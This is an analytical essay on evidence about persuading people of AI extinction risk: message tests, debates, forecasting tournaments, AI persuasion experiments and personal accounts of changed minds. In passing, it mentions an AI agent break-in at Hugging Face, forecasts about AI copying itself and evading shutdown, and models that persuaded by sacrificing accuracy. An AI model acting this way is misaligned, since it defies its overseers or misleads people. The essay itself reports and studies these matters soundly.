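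Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. Of all the message tests, this one comes closest to showing dismissive people change their minds. But the two rounds may have had different participants, and Engagious gives no figures. Engagious also changed other parts of the script. In the new version, the speaker admitted that the risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming films such as *Terminator* and *2001*. This admission may have helped by itself, because it shows listeners who are already thinking "that's a film plot" that the speaker knows how the risk sounds.

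Engagious recommends describing present harms first, then the break-in, then catastrophe, and finally regulation. It had expected that starting with present harms would work, and it doesn't report trying a script that opened with extinction. The results therefore show that this order can work, but not that it works better than starting with extinction.

A more controlled study shows that people can react strongly to severe warnings when they read them properly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. They gave 718 people neutral articles, some of which described AI this way, and found little or no effect. To check that reading could change anyone's views in one sitting, they gave another 97 people excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major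 social harms, including one that compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons.

Those 97 people changed their views substantially. The questions covered losing control of AI, replacing human workers and AI's overall effect on society, among other things. The excerpts mixed catastrophe with other harms, so we can't tell which persuaded them. But the result makes it hard to accept Trippenbach and colleagues' suggestion that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with messages about existential risk. More likely, people engage if they have a reason to read several pages, and these people were each paid $16.50 and had to pass a comprehension test.

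### The case for saying it plainly

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* takes the opposite view. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about AI for many years, wrote it in 2025, shortly before his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Soares argues that listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment and treat a belief in extinction risk as shameful if she seems ashamed of it. They are more likely to take the risk seriously when she presents it as an obvious and serious danger.

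Soares also thinks softened warnings can arouse suspicion. SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He thinks politicians didn't see the bill as being about extinction at all, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. A friend of his who helped draft it concluded instead that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been weaker. Soares concedes that the veto doesn't show which of them is right.

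His main evidence is how people responded to the book. He and his co-author, Yudkowsky, asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. Nearly all the prominent people with whom the authors had some remote connection thought the subject was important, and most offered an endorsement. But few celebrities answered unsolicited emails, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment, though some officials praised the book in private.

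These responses show that some serious people don't laugh at the claim when it is stated bluntly, but we can't tell whether bluntness helped, because no similar group read a softer version of the book. People who thought the title absurd could also have ignored the request. Soares says that some people who praised the book had been quite sceptical at first, but he doesn't say how many, or what convinced them. He was also promoting the book, and the essay asks readers to preorder it.

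Soares also recalls a dinner where worried guests told an elected official only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that he feared superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years. Soares's friends suggested that politicians say such things to please supporters. In any case, the official already held this view, so the guests had underestimated him but did not change his mind.

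Some of Soares's other evidence is too easy to interpret either way. When Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk on a podcast how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity, Soares's friends thought Cruz's dismissive tone was a bad sign. Soares thought it was a good sign that Cruz was considering the danger at all. If dismissive and worried questions both count as progress, it's hard to see what response would count as failure.

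Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, writes that people had advised the campaign group ControlAI to focus on current issues, but it spoke to British lawmakers about extinction and superintelligence instead. In little more than a year it briefed over 150 of them, and 112 have supported its campaign, which also calls for binding regulation. This is good evidence that politicians will put their names to a campaign that mentions extinction. But lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more open to the subject than others, and a campaign about children's safety might have won either more or less support.

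Soares recommends being blunt about content without being arrogant, and he accepts that arrogance can annoy people. He also recommends asking a dismissive person what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't. Research on the general public gives little support for that tactic, since appeals to authority did little to persuade conservatives in the July focus groups or participants in the AI Impacts test.

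### Whether one worry drives out another

If talk of extinction made people care less about present harms, campaigners would have to choose which to talk about. Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether it does. They tested headlines about existential risk, immediate harms and AI's benefits. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with reading none. A negative number would be a sign that the headlines distracted people from those harms.

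| Rating of immediate harms | Round in 2024 | Scale | Change | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
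| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column corrects for the number of predictions the researchers tested, which was 69. Without that correction, three or four would look significant by chance even if all were false. The only negative figure just missed the threshold for significance, and it didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger (4,800 people instead of 3,000). If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI in general. The debate "shouldn't be 'either-or,'" Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release.

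The experiments show that people can worry about extinction and nearer harms at the same time. However, participants could give every harm a high rating, whereas those in the Seismic test had to choose. A newspaper editor with space for one story about AI also has to choose, as does a campaigner with only ten seconds of someone's attention.

### Facts or goals

Most of these findings are compatible. Americans choosing between single sentences can prefer the ones about jobs, while national security experts admire a whole book about extinction. Both camps think the danger is real and want laws to reduce it. They disagree mainly about what a message should achieve.

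Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise people. They hope that anger about chatbots and teenage suicide will lead to safety testing, independent audits and legal liability, which governments could later use against catastrophic risks. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that protests against a future superintelligence "can only rally so many people", at least for now. Mobilising people over nearer harms doesn't depend much on whether they believe AI could cause human extinction.

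The difference between informing people and mobilising them matters a great deal to Soares. He wants listeners to understand the danger he actually fears, so that they will demand laws strong enough to prevent it. Someone who thinks over the argument for extinction and finds a flaw has been informed but may not act, while a false claim can get someone to sign a petition without understanding the danger.

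Messages about nearer harms can be just as speculative as messages about extinction, and testing how persuasive they are won't reveal this. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) tested more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist ones about AI did most to increase support for the Democrats. The example script it prints opens with a prediction that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, objects in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that employment research supports nothing near that figure, and accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation".

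Suppose researchers send 1,000 people a message about jobs and another 1,000 a message about extinction. In the jobs group, 120 people sign a petition for safer AI and 20 sign one to ban superintelligence. In the extinction group, 80 sign the petition for safer AI and 50 sign the one for a ban. From these results, Seismic could reasonably say that the jobs message worked better because it got more signatures for safer AI, and Soares could say that the extinction message did because it got more for a ban.

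Seismic and Soares would still disagree about what happens next. Seismic's plan depends on laws against nearer harms expanding to protect against catastrophe, and Seismic admits that campaigns could get no further than parental controls for chatbots. Soares's plan depends on plain warnings persuading enough people to pass much stricter laws. Both plans rest on political forecasts that message tests can't check.

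## Talks, conversations and long debates

People at a talk or debate hear much more of the argument than they would in a one-sentence warning, and they can raise objections with the person making it. But people given more time and more argument haven't reliably changed their minds more. A one-hour session at Harvard raised many newcomers' estimates of the risk, while eight weeks of paid discussion barely changed the estimates of a group of experienced forecasters.

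### A Harvard audience and British lawmakers

On 11 March 2026, Soares argued in a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able than earlier kinds of AI to understand what people want.

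Before and after the event, people chose one of seven bands for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match, the median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. The mean, calculated from the middle of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median exaggerates the change because it can only move by a whole band. Of the 89, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and six chose a lower one.

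The people who said they had known least about the subject moved most. (The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about it.)

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

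These groups are small. Nine newcomers moved up, and if each moved by a single 20-point band, that would account for the whole average of 12. Only two of the ten self-described experts moved down, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make more of the objections, such as the one about language models. The experts may also have heard Soares's case before and learned nothing new from it.

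The pattern is harder to interpret because the talk could have affected which row of the table people ended up in. They reported their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard a surprising argument may have concluded that she knew little beforehand, while someone unimpressed may have felt that she already knew it all.

There was no control group, and the speaker was also an author of the book and of the paper. Kestin and Soares calculate that the results fit a general upward shift 3,734 times better than they fit equal chances of moving up or down. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but politeness or the mood of the room could still explain the shift. People also became more confident in their estimates, especially those who had raised them, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of a real change of mind. But people impressed by a good speaker would also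 feel more confident that evening.

We can learn very little from the event about people who begin by dismissing the claim, because hardly any seem to have come. Before Soares spoke, 57% of the 89 already put the risk at 40% or higher, and 93% agreed with the CAIS sentence. Six people didn't agree with it before the talk and four didn't afterwards, and some of these may have been neutral rather than opposed.

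The campaign group ControlAI briefed British lawmakers who hadn't chosen to attend a lecture on the subject. By its own figures, 112 lawmakers support its campaign. If all of them were briefed before giving their support, as many as three-quarters of the lawmakers it briefed became supporters. In one respect this is stronger evidence than an anonymous survey, because politicians risk ridicule when they put their names to a warning about extinction.

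The support of 112 lawmakers for ControlAI's campaign for binding regulation isn't evidence that they changed their minds. We don't know what they thought beforehand, and a lawmaker might back the campaign because she worries about deepfakes rather than extinction. To learn how briefings affect sceptics, we would need to know how many lawmakers ControlAI invited and what each of them thought before the briefing.

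### Two long exchanges between forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought sceptics and worried people together for much longer. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for specialists in AI and other dangers, and for superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events. The participants worked together and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments.

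The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a wider range of catastrophes caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither group persuaded the other much. Of the specialists, 42% had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

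Scott Alexander and other readers thought the tournament hadn't tested the argument fairly. He suggested that many participants had barely encountered it before, and that even a smart person might not absorb it in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again, with 22 people and one main question.

Eleven of the participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about the risk, and were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended some of them. The Institute paid everyone by the hour, for up to ten hours a week over eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

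The sceptics began by reading a long series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most later questioned specialists, including one from DeepMind. Everyone argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views and look for evidence that might change those views.

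The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This term meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. Losing control to AI without such a collapse didn't count.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
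| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five points, almost entirely because the worried group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six credited the way politicians and the public had begun to respond to AI, not anything a sceptic had told them. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a public statement by leading figures. This was evidently the CAIS statement, which was written to make alarm easier to voice and came out the day before the project ended.

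Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and one gave no reason. The third had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that leaves people alive. That person's forecast fell because of how catastrophe was defined, and they may have been just as worried as before.

Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another raised a forecast only to correct a typing error. The lowest forecast in the group rose from one in a billion to one in a million. That could be the corrected typing error, or one sceptic may have changed their mind by a factor of a thousand, which would not have affected the median.

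Even the small narrowing is weak evidence of persuasion. The Institute chose these people because they were so far apart, and people with extreme answers tend to give less extreme ones when asked again. The Institute also had no comparison group of equally divided forecasters who spent the eight weeks on something else.

### Why the argument changed so little

To check whether the two sides had misunderstood each other, the Institute asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on both sides. The worried participants' versions of the sceptics' arguments closely matched what the sceptics wrote themselves, and the reverse was also true. Some people still felt misunderstood, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But the sceptics had spent 80 hours on the subject, so their rejection was considered rather than hasty.

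Many of the sceptics also described themselves as concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". They agreed with the worried group about some things that sceptics elsewhere deny. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including widespread misery and the loss of half the population, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

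The two groups disagreed largely about speed. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics also thought killing everyone would be extremely hard. When asked instead how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, their median estimate rose tenfold to 1%. The worried group's was 32%, so the strict definition of catastrophe explains only part of the gap.

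The disagreement rested on different assumptions about what normally happens. The sceptics pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, so they thought many things would have to go wrong in a short time for humanity to die out by 2100. The worried group pointed to the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive something more intelligent than itself. Each group thought the other's view depended on many unlikely events. Both starting points are reasonable, and more discussion couldn't settle which one fits AI better.

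The groups also differed over how much an argument can prove. The sceptics doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are much use for predicting the future. This resembles what Alexander calls epistemic learned helplessness, in which a person can follow every step, find no mistake, and still think that such arguments usually turn out to be wrong. Explaining the argument again or more clearly won't help much with someone who has this attitude.

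Rosenberg and colleagues also say that causes unrelated to evidence, such as motivated reasoning, may have played a part. These could have affected either group, and the results can't show how much they mattered.

Experience with the subject may be another reason, since an argument may have most of its effect the first time a person hears it properly. At Harvard, the people who had heard most about AI risk changed their views least, and readers of Alexander's blog who knew little about it seem to have changed theirs more than those who knew it well. The sceptics in the Institute's project had already been through a five-month tournament, and the worried participants had thought about AI for a living.

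### What would change the forecasters' minds

The Institute asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds. The answers had to be known by 2030. The participants and the Institute came up with about 250 ideas. Everyone then made forecasts on 33 of these, taking about ten minutes on each, and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. The table gives each group's median probability of catastrophe by 2100, depending on whether certain events happen first. Participants supplied the figures for cases where the event happens, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the others.

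| Event by 2030 | Worried, if it happens | Worried, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The typical superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
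| Major powers fight a declared war for a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 20% | 23.8% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| The American economy grows by 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These figures are rough because each group had 11 people. The forecasters answered both a quick and a more careful version of a question about what they would predict if AI killed growing numbers of people in separate incidents. The worried group's median forecast was 37% in the quick version and 17% in the careful one.

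The question about AI evading shutdown did most to bring the two sides together, but it didn't do much. Take the middle pair of all the possible pairings of a sceptic with a worried person. Rosenberg and colleagues call them Blake, who began at 0.2%, and Yael, who began at 22.9%. If testers find these abilities, Blake goes to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they end up further apart. If testers don't find them, Blake hardly moves and Yael drops to 19.4%. Taking the chance of such a finding as 22%, which is between their two forecasts, the gap they can expect is

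0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

That is about one point narrower than the 22.7 they started with, because Yael would have grown calmer when nothing happened.

Sceptics with very low estimates can't expect the answer to any single question to change those estimates much. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. If she also thought there was a 20% chance that some discovery would raise her estimate to 1%, her estimate should already be at least 0.2% (20% of 1%). To be consistent, she can give such a discovery at most a 10% chance. An unlikely discovery could still change her view a lot. The median sceptic gave only a 1% chance that testers would find those dangerous abilities, but would become ten times as worried if they did.

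For both groups, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would be far less worried if three of the five researchers on its list, which included Soares, halved their estimates of the risk. The same news would not change the median sceptic's estimate. These responses might reflect loyalty, but they can also be sensible, since a change of mind by someone whose judgement you trust suggests that they have learned something important. An outsider who wants to persuade sceptics may do better by convincing someone they respect than by addressing them directly.

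Faster economic growth, compulsory testing of AI before release, and a party divide over AI are popular topics, but they made no difference to the median person in either group. AI solving novel mathematics problems would hardly move the sceptics either. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI reached that standard in 2025. Both forecasts were too late, which counts somewhat against their judgement of how fast AI is improving, but by the sceptics' own account, their view of extinction didn't depend on mathematical ability.

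Instead they wanted real demonstrations of AI seeking power or harming people. The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to such a demonstration than anything they could have pointed to in 2023, though it doesn't show that an AI system can copy itself and evade shutdown in the outside world. It would be useful to ask the same 22 people the same questions now.

### What conversation adds to reading

At Harvard and in the Institute's project, we can't separate the effect of talking from the effect of what people learned. Experiments on other topics have come closer to separating them, mostly by having people talk with an AI system, which lets researchers change one thing at a time.

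*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The models argued for a position chosen in advance, and people rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

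Talking to GPT-4o moved people's views by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for reading a 200-word message it wrote. The difference was slightly larger for GPT-4.5. But a nine-minute conversation contains far more material than a 200-word message, so the extra three points may not come from the back-and-forth itself.

The most persuasive instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which worked 27% better than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that rely on listening to people or appealing to their values did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person's background added less than one point. Across instructions, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, but this comparison rests on only a handful of instructions.

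Claims could persuade people without being true, and the methods that made AI models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Someone who changes her mind after a conversation may therefore have learned something, or she may have believed a false claim that was stated confidently.

A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is less than the two-thirds Alexander found among his blog's readers, though dropouts may have inflated his figure. People who agree with a warning at the end of a talk may well return most of the way to their earlier views.

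Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, looked more closely at what makes a conversation change someone's mind. They recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, asked for their reasons, and had an AI system argue against it. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, belief started at about 80 on a 100-point scale. The researchers altered one feature of the conversation at a time.

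| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its answers short | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly worse. Most groups had about 130 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six points or more, and friendliness or length might still matter a little. If participants had mainly been trying to please the researchers (a demand effect), telling them the AI's purpose should have made them change their views more, but it didn't.

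The second experiment compared a full conversation with a single message that answered the person's stated reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, by 11.8 after the message, and by 1.4 in a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic. After subtracting the control group's drop, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect. Most of the effect therefore came from evidence that addressed the person's own reasons, and a well-chosen letter could also provide such evidence.

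A human with enough knowledge could probably do the same. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that such conversations work even when people think they are talking to a person. But people usually can't recall the relevant facts on whatever subject comes up. Soares had the facts at Harvard, but he couldn't ask each of the 180 people why they doubted him.

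### Evidence about a future event

Some objections to the extinction claim resemble the ones these systems are good at answering. Someone who thinks AI only does what people program it to do is mistaken about how engineers build it, and a patient friend or chatbot can explain how a system learns from data. Someone who thinks AI agents never act against instructions can read about Hugging Face. If people quickly dismiss the risk because of mistakes like these, a few minutes of relevant facts may well make them less dismissive.

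But a conspiracy theory is usually about something that has already happened, so people can consult records and witnesses. Nobody has a record of what a superintelligence did, so the kind of evidence that can reduce belief in a past plot may not exist for a future catastrophe. The forecasters in the Institute's project shared facts for eight weeks and still disagreed about which ones were relevant, such as the usual pace of change or the fate of large mammals.

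The conspiracy experiments also tested a change in the opposite direction. Participants all began at 50 or above, and the AI gave them reasons to doubt a specific belief. Someone who dismisses extinction starts near zero and may have no worked-out view to correct. To become worried, she has to accept several new steps in an argument, and one good fact will rarely establish them all.

Past exposure might also matter, though the evidence conflicts. Costello and colleagues found that the number of counterarguments people had already heard made no detectable difference, but familiarity did seem to matter at Harvard. This may be because the AI could find a reply that was new to each person, while Soares gave everyone the same talk. People who remembered earlier counterarguments as weak did change their minds less. Someone who has heard a case for AI risk and found it weak, even if it was a good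 one, may therefore be harder to persuade than someone who has heard none.

Unlike the evidence on many conspiracy theories, the evidence on extinction doesn't all point one way. A chatbot could tell a sceptic about rogue agents, or tell a worried person about the long record of failed prophecies and the weak points in Carlsmith's six steps. The models in the British experiments persuaded people of whichever position the researchers had assigned. An experiment on AI risk should therefore include two conversations, one arguing that the danger is serious and one arguing that it isn't, and should report separately on people who thought the claim ridiculous at the start. If the two conversations moved those people ten points in opposite directions, we would know that they could be persuaded, but not which conversation had brought them closer to the truth.

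## Accounts by people who changed their minds

The sceptics in the forecasting project argued for eight weeks and hardly changed their views. Some well-known people have changed theirs much more, and several have described how it happened. Most had heard the argument for extinction risk, or at least accepted that machines could one day match people, but had decided that the danger was too distant or too doubtful to worry about. Few had thought the idea ridiculous.

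### Three scientists surprised by machines

Yoshua Bengio began his research career in 1986 and for most of it thought of AI as pure science. In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalls reading an early version of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on losing control of AI. He understood the argument but still believed AI research was on a good course.

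His reasons were common among his colleagues. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening. He thought nobody could design safety measures for future machines that would probably work very differently from current ones. He also expected AI to greatly benefit society long before it became dangerous.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language, which he hadn't expected. GPT-4 was then clearly better at deliberate reasoning. He had argued in his papers that such reasoning required ingredients that AI systems still lacked, yet the improvement had probably come mainly from more computing power and more or better data. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

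Time's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that Bengio needed all winter and much of spring to adjust. In that time he signed the open letter calling for a pause and began reading more about AI safety. He concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. So he changed his mind about how fast AI was advancing before he studied control in any depth.

Bengio also describes how painful it was to think that his life's work might do great harm, and he suspects that people in his position tend to brush such thoughts aside. He often thinks of his grandchild, who was 20 months old when he wrote the essay. The child was born about a year before ChatGPT came out, so the birth alone can't explain when he changed his mind. Bengio doesn't claim to know what will happen, and he assumes that biases still affect his thinking. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he adds that he "would really like to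 be convinced that we need not worry".

In an interview before May 2023, recalled in the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton, Neural Network Pioneer, on Artificial Intelligence*, Geoffrey Hinton largely dismissed apocalyptic scenarios and praised Google for guarding against the risks. He then realised that digital systems had an advantage over brains that he hadn't fully appreciated. In an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton*, a page of notes about him, he traces this realisation to his research at Google on language models that would run on low-power analog hardware.

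The advantage of a digital model is that thousands of computers can run identical copies of it, each learning from different data and then sharing what it has learned with the others. People have to share knowledge through language, and Bengio puts the capacity of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading aloud a model made of a trillion 16-bit numbers would take about 13,000 years, whereas computers can copy it in hours or less.

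Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton told MIT Technology Review he had "suddenly switched" his views and now expected machines to become much more intelligent than people. He then asked how we could survive that. He had therefore changed his mind about machine intelligence, and his worry about extinction followed. He also says, in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, that "nobody really knows what's going to happen".

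Newspapers made much of Hinton's resignation from Google, and Fortune reported that he had resigned specifically to share his concerns. But Sara Brown, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported that he also gave his age as a reason. Two years later he told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway. This doesn't make his warning less sincere, but resigning was a much smaller sacrifice if he was about to retire.

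The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book about minds, music and mathematics. He learned to program around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. In a podcast interview that Amy Jo Kim published as *Doug Hofstadter* in June 2023, he said he had always thought computers could match people in principle, but he wasn't worried because he expected it to take hundreds of years.

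Hofstadter began to have doubts perhaps 20 years before the interview. Computers beat the best players at chess and then at Go, learned to translate, answered difficult questions and wrote poetry. Language models surprised him because signals pass through them in only one direction, and he had never imagined that a network without loops could produce deep thinking. Commenters on *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post about the interview, pointed out that such a model feeds each word it produces back in as input, which is a kind of loop.

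Hofstadter told Kim that he was terrified and thought about it practically every day. He didn't know whether machines would overtake people in 5 years or 20. He also didn't know whether that would mean the end of humanity, but he found it conceivable. His clearest fear was that people would become as insignificant beside AI as cockroaches are beside people. He still criticised the systems, mentioning a chatbot's "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, which fails at n = 1. *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (The Decoder, July 2023) quoted him calling it "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as reliable authorities.

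According to the forum post, Hofstadter had been privately expressing views like those in the interview since at least 2014, so part of what changed in 2023 was what he said in public. The interview looked like a sudden reversal because he had vigorously criticised earlier language models and many people had cited him.

### Two people who investigated from outside

Holden Karnofsky wrote the fullest account. He first heard of the risk in 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he says he found the subject fascinating and accepted that very powerful AI was possible and might not share human values. But MIRI, the group making the case, had almost no support from people with relevant expertise, and many people he spoke to found its views silly. He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments and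 weren't bothering to give them.

By 2012 Karnofsky thought he had found an objection. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts on its own. He thought it could instead be a tool, like a map program that suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. He published this objection at length, along with his doubts about MIRI.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met people who worked in AI. He got the sense that their colleagues weren't interested in the risk, or were afraid of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In June 2014 he wrote that the field's inactivity probably didn't reflect justified confidence. The biggest change came with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Karnofsky would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack. Instead, it got much favourable attention, and Russell agreed that the problem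 was real. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his own objection about tools.

A conference in early 2015 completed the change, about eight years after he first heard of the risk. He had also learned more about machine learning, and had come to think that agents might be easier to build than tools and that people would struggle to see how either worked inside. He decided that no academic field had real expertise on the subject, and therefore that there were no expert objections he had yet to hear.

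This removed his main reason for doubting the argument, but it didn't show that the argument was right. Experts' silence about a claim isn't evidence for or against it if none of them have examined it. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he wasn't certain he had been right to change his mind, and that he still sympathised with people who held his former views.

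Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, came to the subject while writing a book about the Rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's blog posts. He could follow their argument, but it sounded to him like science fiction. In *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, in The Irish Times, he recalls someone telling him, "I don't expect your children to die of old age," meaning that AI would either kill them or make them immortal.

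Chivers then compared the risk from AI with the risk of his children dying in a road accident, which he put at 0.5% and already worried about a great deal. He wrote that surveys of AI researchers gave an average probability of 15–20% to an existential catastrophe. Even if that estimate was too high by a factor of ten, the chance was still 1 or 2%, which was more than the road risk. The conclusion depends on the factor of ten, though. If the estimate was too high by a factor of a thousand, the chance would be about 0.02%, much lower than the road risk.

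The arithmetic didn't settle Chivers's feelings. *Book review*, a post by a long-standing member of the Rationalist community, describes how he dealt with his conflicting attitudes through "internal double crux", an exercise taught by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a group linked to the Rationalists. It involves treating two conflicting feelings as sides of a debate and explaining each in turn. In *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, as his book is now titled, Chivers recounts telling the head of CFAR, "I'm scared for my children."

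Such an exercise may help someone notice that he is resisting a conclusion because it frightens him, but it can't show how likely the conclusion is. The setting may also have mattered, since a person who examines his doubts with a teacher from a community worried about AI may feel some pressure to overcome them.

Chivers was still worried in September 2025, when he discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025). He suspected they were too confident of disaster, but he called even a 25% chance "at least three orders of magnitude too high", by which he seems to mean that he would accept a risk of at most 0.025%. A 1% risk would be at least 40 times that limit. He can therefore doubt most of the book's case and still want the companies to explain themselves. He wished the head of an AI company would write a chapter-by-chapter rebuttal.

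A more ordinary reader wrote the blog post *On AI Doom*, which dates from 2025 or later. The blogger read what worried people were saying and was surprised by how intelligent and nuanced their discussions were. It also helped that, in the blogger's words, they had been "disconcertingly right so far". One part of the post argues against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but the next is headed "Everybody Might Still Die".

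### People who became less worried

People who stop worrying have less reason to write about it, because they have nothing to warn anyone about. They may also not notice when they changed their minds. Someone who expects AI systems to start evading human control may worry a little less each year that this doesn't happen, without any single event to write about.

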